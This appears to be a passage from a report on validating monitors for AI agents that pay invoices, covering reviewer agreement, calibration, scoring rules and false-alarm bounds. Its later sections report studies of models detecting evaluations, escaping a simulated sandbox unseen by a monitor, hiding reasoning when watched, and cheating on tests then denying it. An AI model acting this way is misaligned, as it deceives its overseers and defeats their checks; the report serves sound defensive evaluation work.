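Natural runs don't come with labels, so people have to supply them. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 runs. Each lists 50 as bad, but only 25 runs are on both lists. The reviewers still agree on 950 runs, or 95%, because most runs are plainly healthy.

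Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 5% of runs at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Low agreement between reviewers limits what any test can show. A detector that copied the first reviewer exactly would have a detection rate of only 50% when scored against the second. Nobody could tell from that result whether the detector was bad or the definition was unclear.

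Pinjari cites a kappa of 0.82 for the annotators of StepShield, the collection of coding-agent runs, and 94.5% human agreement on where errors occur in another dataset, TrajAD. The second figure does not necessarily show stronger agreement, because a raw percentage, unlike kappa, is not corrected for agreement by chance.

Even careful reviewers will disagree about some cases, such as the Philadelphia police tip. The company can ask the clerk what a request was supposed to cover, but the clerk may not have thought about it. It is better to record such runs as disputed, and report results with and without them, than to force a label. If two of three reviewers call a step drifting, the tester can also score the trust system's estimate against 0.67 instead of 1.

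Using a language model to settle disagreements over labels is risky. Pinjari used one to screen AgentDrift's labels and found that it misclassified the hard negatives. A manual audit then covered 1,200 of the 12,536 runs. Human reviewers can also agree on a wrong label. If two of them both overlook white text on a white page, they will agree that the run was healthy.

### Whether 20% means 20%

The cost threshold for holding a payment works only if the trust system's probabilities are accurate. An estimator is calibrated if, of the moments it rates 20% likely to be bad, about 20% prove to be bad. To check this, the company groups moments by their estimate and counts what reviewers found. These results are invented:

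| Estimated chance of a bad state | Moments | Proved bad | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The last row has the largest error, but it does little harm, because the system would hold almost any payment at a risk of either 60% or 80%. The error in the first row matters more. If a needless hold costs €20, the threshold for holding a €1,000 payment is a risk of about 2%. The system estimates the risk at 1% and pays, although the true risk is 3% and holding would be cheaper.

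The counts also have some uncertainty. If the 400 moments in the third row were independent, the true share could plausibly be from 16% to 24%. Moments from the same run are not independent, so the range is wider if they came from only 40 runs.

Scores from language models need this check before anyone treats them as probabilities. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks a model to rate an agent's behavior from 0 to 100 and suggests reading the number as the probability of something unethical. The same prompt says that 50 means the model has no idea. But if 1% of a company's runs are bad, a monitor with no evidence should answer 1, not 50. The company can correct such scores by replacing each one with the share of bad cases it found at that score. It can then test the corrected scores on new runs.

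Calibration alone does not make an estimator useful. In the table, 455 of 10,000 moments were bad. A system that estimated 4.55% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not distinguish one payment from another.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, takes both problems into account, and lower is better. If bad counts as 1 and healthy as 0, an estimate of 20% scores 0.04 when the moment was healthy and 0.64 when it was bad. The estimator in the table scores 0.0399 and the constant answer scores 0.0434, so the estimator is only about 8% better. When bad states are rare, nearly every system has a small Brier score, so the comparison with a constant answer is more informative than the score itself.

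### Validating beliefs and decisions separately

Dixon's *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (June 2026) applies the same idea to several hidden states. The multiclass Brier score sums the squared errors across all the states. In the earlier filter example, the belief after the flag and the unfamiliar payee was 17.1% on task, 1.9% drifting, 1.7% misinformed and 79.4% injected. The score is 0.07 if the agent really was injected and 1.32 if it was on task, out of a maximum of 2. The score also gets worse when the filter mistakes a stale ledger for an attack, whereas a score for only "bad" or "healthy" does not.

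The framework also uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the filter gave to the true state. This score is 0.23 if the agent was injected and 1.77 if it was on task. A filter that gave the true state a probability of zero would score infinity, so the logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the other score does. For both scores, a filter gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities, so exaggerating its confidence does not help.

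Dixon proposes testing beliefs, forecasts, decisions and objectives separately, because a wrong belief can still lead to a good outcome. Suppose the filter gives an injected agent a 2% chance of being injected, but the payment is so large that the system holds it anyway. A test that counted only losses would record a success. A test of the belief would reveal the error before it affected a smaller payment. The company can test the decisions by comparing them with a simple benchmark policy, such as holding every payment above €1,000. To test the objective, it has to check whether a needless hold actually costs €20.

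Calibration cannot fix a wrong list of states. In Dixon's investing case study, the filter kept giving a high probability to a state called "crisis" while markets did fairly well. Dixon suggests that the state had come to cover several kinds of uncertainty. An invoice filter could likewise give "injected" a high probability if a supplier changed its invoice layout and none of the four states explained the strange signals. Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "none of these", and if they often do, the company needs to revise the list.

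### What zero false alarms can show

Dubey's fixed checks flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the telemetry monitor flagged 11. But 63 runs are too few to rule out a fairly high false alarm rate for the fixed checks. If their true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 63 independent runs is (1 − p)^63. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.6%, which is the 95% upper bound. At that rate, 10,000 healthy runs would produce about 460 false alarms.

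| Healthy runs, none flagged | 95% upper bound | False alarms in 10,000 runs at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63 | 4.6% | 460 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,825 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

If a check flags none of the healthy runs in a test, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3 divided by the number of those runs. Dubey's check on the form of tool results flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts the limit at about 0.16%. This is much stronger evidence that false alarms are rare than the same result from a small test would be.

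The same limit applies to detection. A language model that Dubey tested as a judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift, but a judge with a true detection rate of 87% would also catch all 21 about one time in 20. These bounds also assume that the test runs resemble the company's own, so thousands of clean runs on other tasks would not show how the system handles Norwell's invoices.

### What a buyer or auditor should ask for

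Suppose a vendor tests its trust system on 120 bad runs, 40 for each state, and reports these invented results:

| Result | Vendor's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Detection by state | Drifting 32 of 40, misinformed 10 of 40, injected 36 of 40 |
| Delay | Median of one step, with 60 of 78 alarms before the payment |
| Losses prevented | €110,000 of €290,000 |
| False alarms per day | 2, at 100 runs a day |
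| After a change of model | 30 a day with the old settings, 3 a day after recalibration |

The system detected 65% of the bad runs overall but missed three quarters of the misinformed ones. The median delay is short, but it excludes the 42 runs with no alarm. The system stopped only half of the bad runs in time, because in the rest the alarm came too late or not at all.

The estimator prevented an even smaller share of the losses, 38%, so it must have missed some of the larger payments. A buyer should also compare it with a simple rule. If holding every payment above €5,000 would have prevented €90,000 of the same losses, the estimator prevents €20,000 more than the rule. The buyer still has to compare the cost of needless holds under each.

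False alarms per day are easier to judge than a percentage. Two a day would cost this company €40, but at the same rate a company with 10,000 runs a day would have 200. The last row matters because a monitor calibrated on one model can fail on another. The vendor should report results before and after recalibration, and how many new healthy runs it required. It should report the same figures for a new tool.

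### Models that suspect a test

All of these results assume that an agent behaves in a test as it does at work. Findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, make this assumption harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

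In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

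The furniture company's test results could make the agent look healthier than it is. Suppose the agent drifts in 1% of test runs and 3% of ordinary ones. A filter that took its starting probability of drift from the tests would use a third of the correct value. The detection rate measured in the tests could also be wrong if drift is more visible in one setting than in the other.

The company can measure part of this effect by running the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a supplier called "Test Supplier Ltd", and once with realistic names and a full mailbox. If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, the company should not rely on the artificial one. Similar behavior in both would be only mildly reassuring, because the agent might recognize both as tests. Reviewing a random sample of real runs is a better check.

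AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

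### Written reasoning as a signal

Reading the agent's reasoning as well as its actions should help. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that could read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. AISI's findings suggest that this advantage may shrink, because a model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the tested models.

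Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes writes less when it knows someone is monitoring its reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

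*AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an earlier AISI study in which all five models cheated on some of their 475 test runs. Some wrote hardly any reasoning about the step where they cheated, and when AISI asked them afterward, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

A trust system should treat a suspicious sentence as strong evidence of injection and its absence as weak evidence against it. Suppose an injected agent writes something incriminating in 60% of steps and a healthy agent in 0.5%. A step without such a sentence then multiplies the odds of injection by 0.40. If a model update lowers the injected agent's rate to 10%, the correct multiplier becomes 0.90. A filter that kept the old value and treated the steps as independent would cut the odds by a factor of about 95 after five steps without an incriminating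 sentence, when it should cut them by only about 40%. The company would have to measure these rates again for every new model.

### Testing after approval

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a one-time certificate cannot bound later behavior under an adaptive adversary. An auditor's approval should therefore come with continued testing and a way to withdraw it.

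The company could review 300 randomly chosen runs each month, including runs that raised no alarm. If reviewers found no bad runs that the detectors had missed, the 95% upper bound on the share of such runs that month would be about 1%. The company could also plant test cases, as in AWS's graduated autonomy design, to check whether the detectors still respond. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, which is another reason to give any approval an expiry date.
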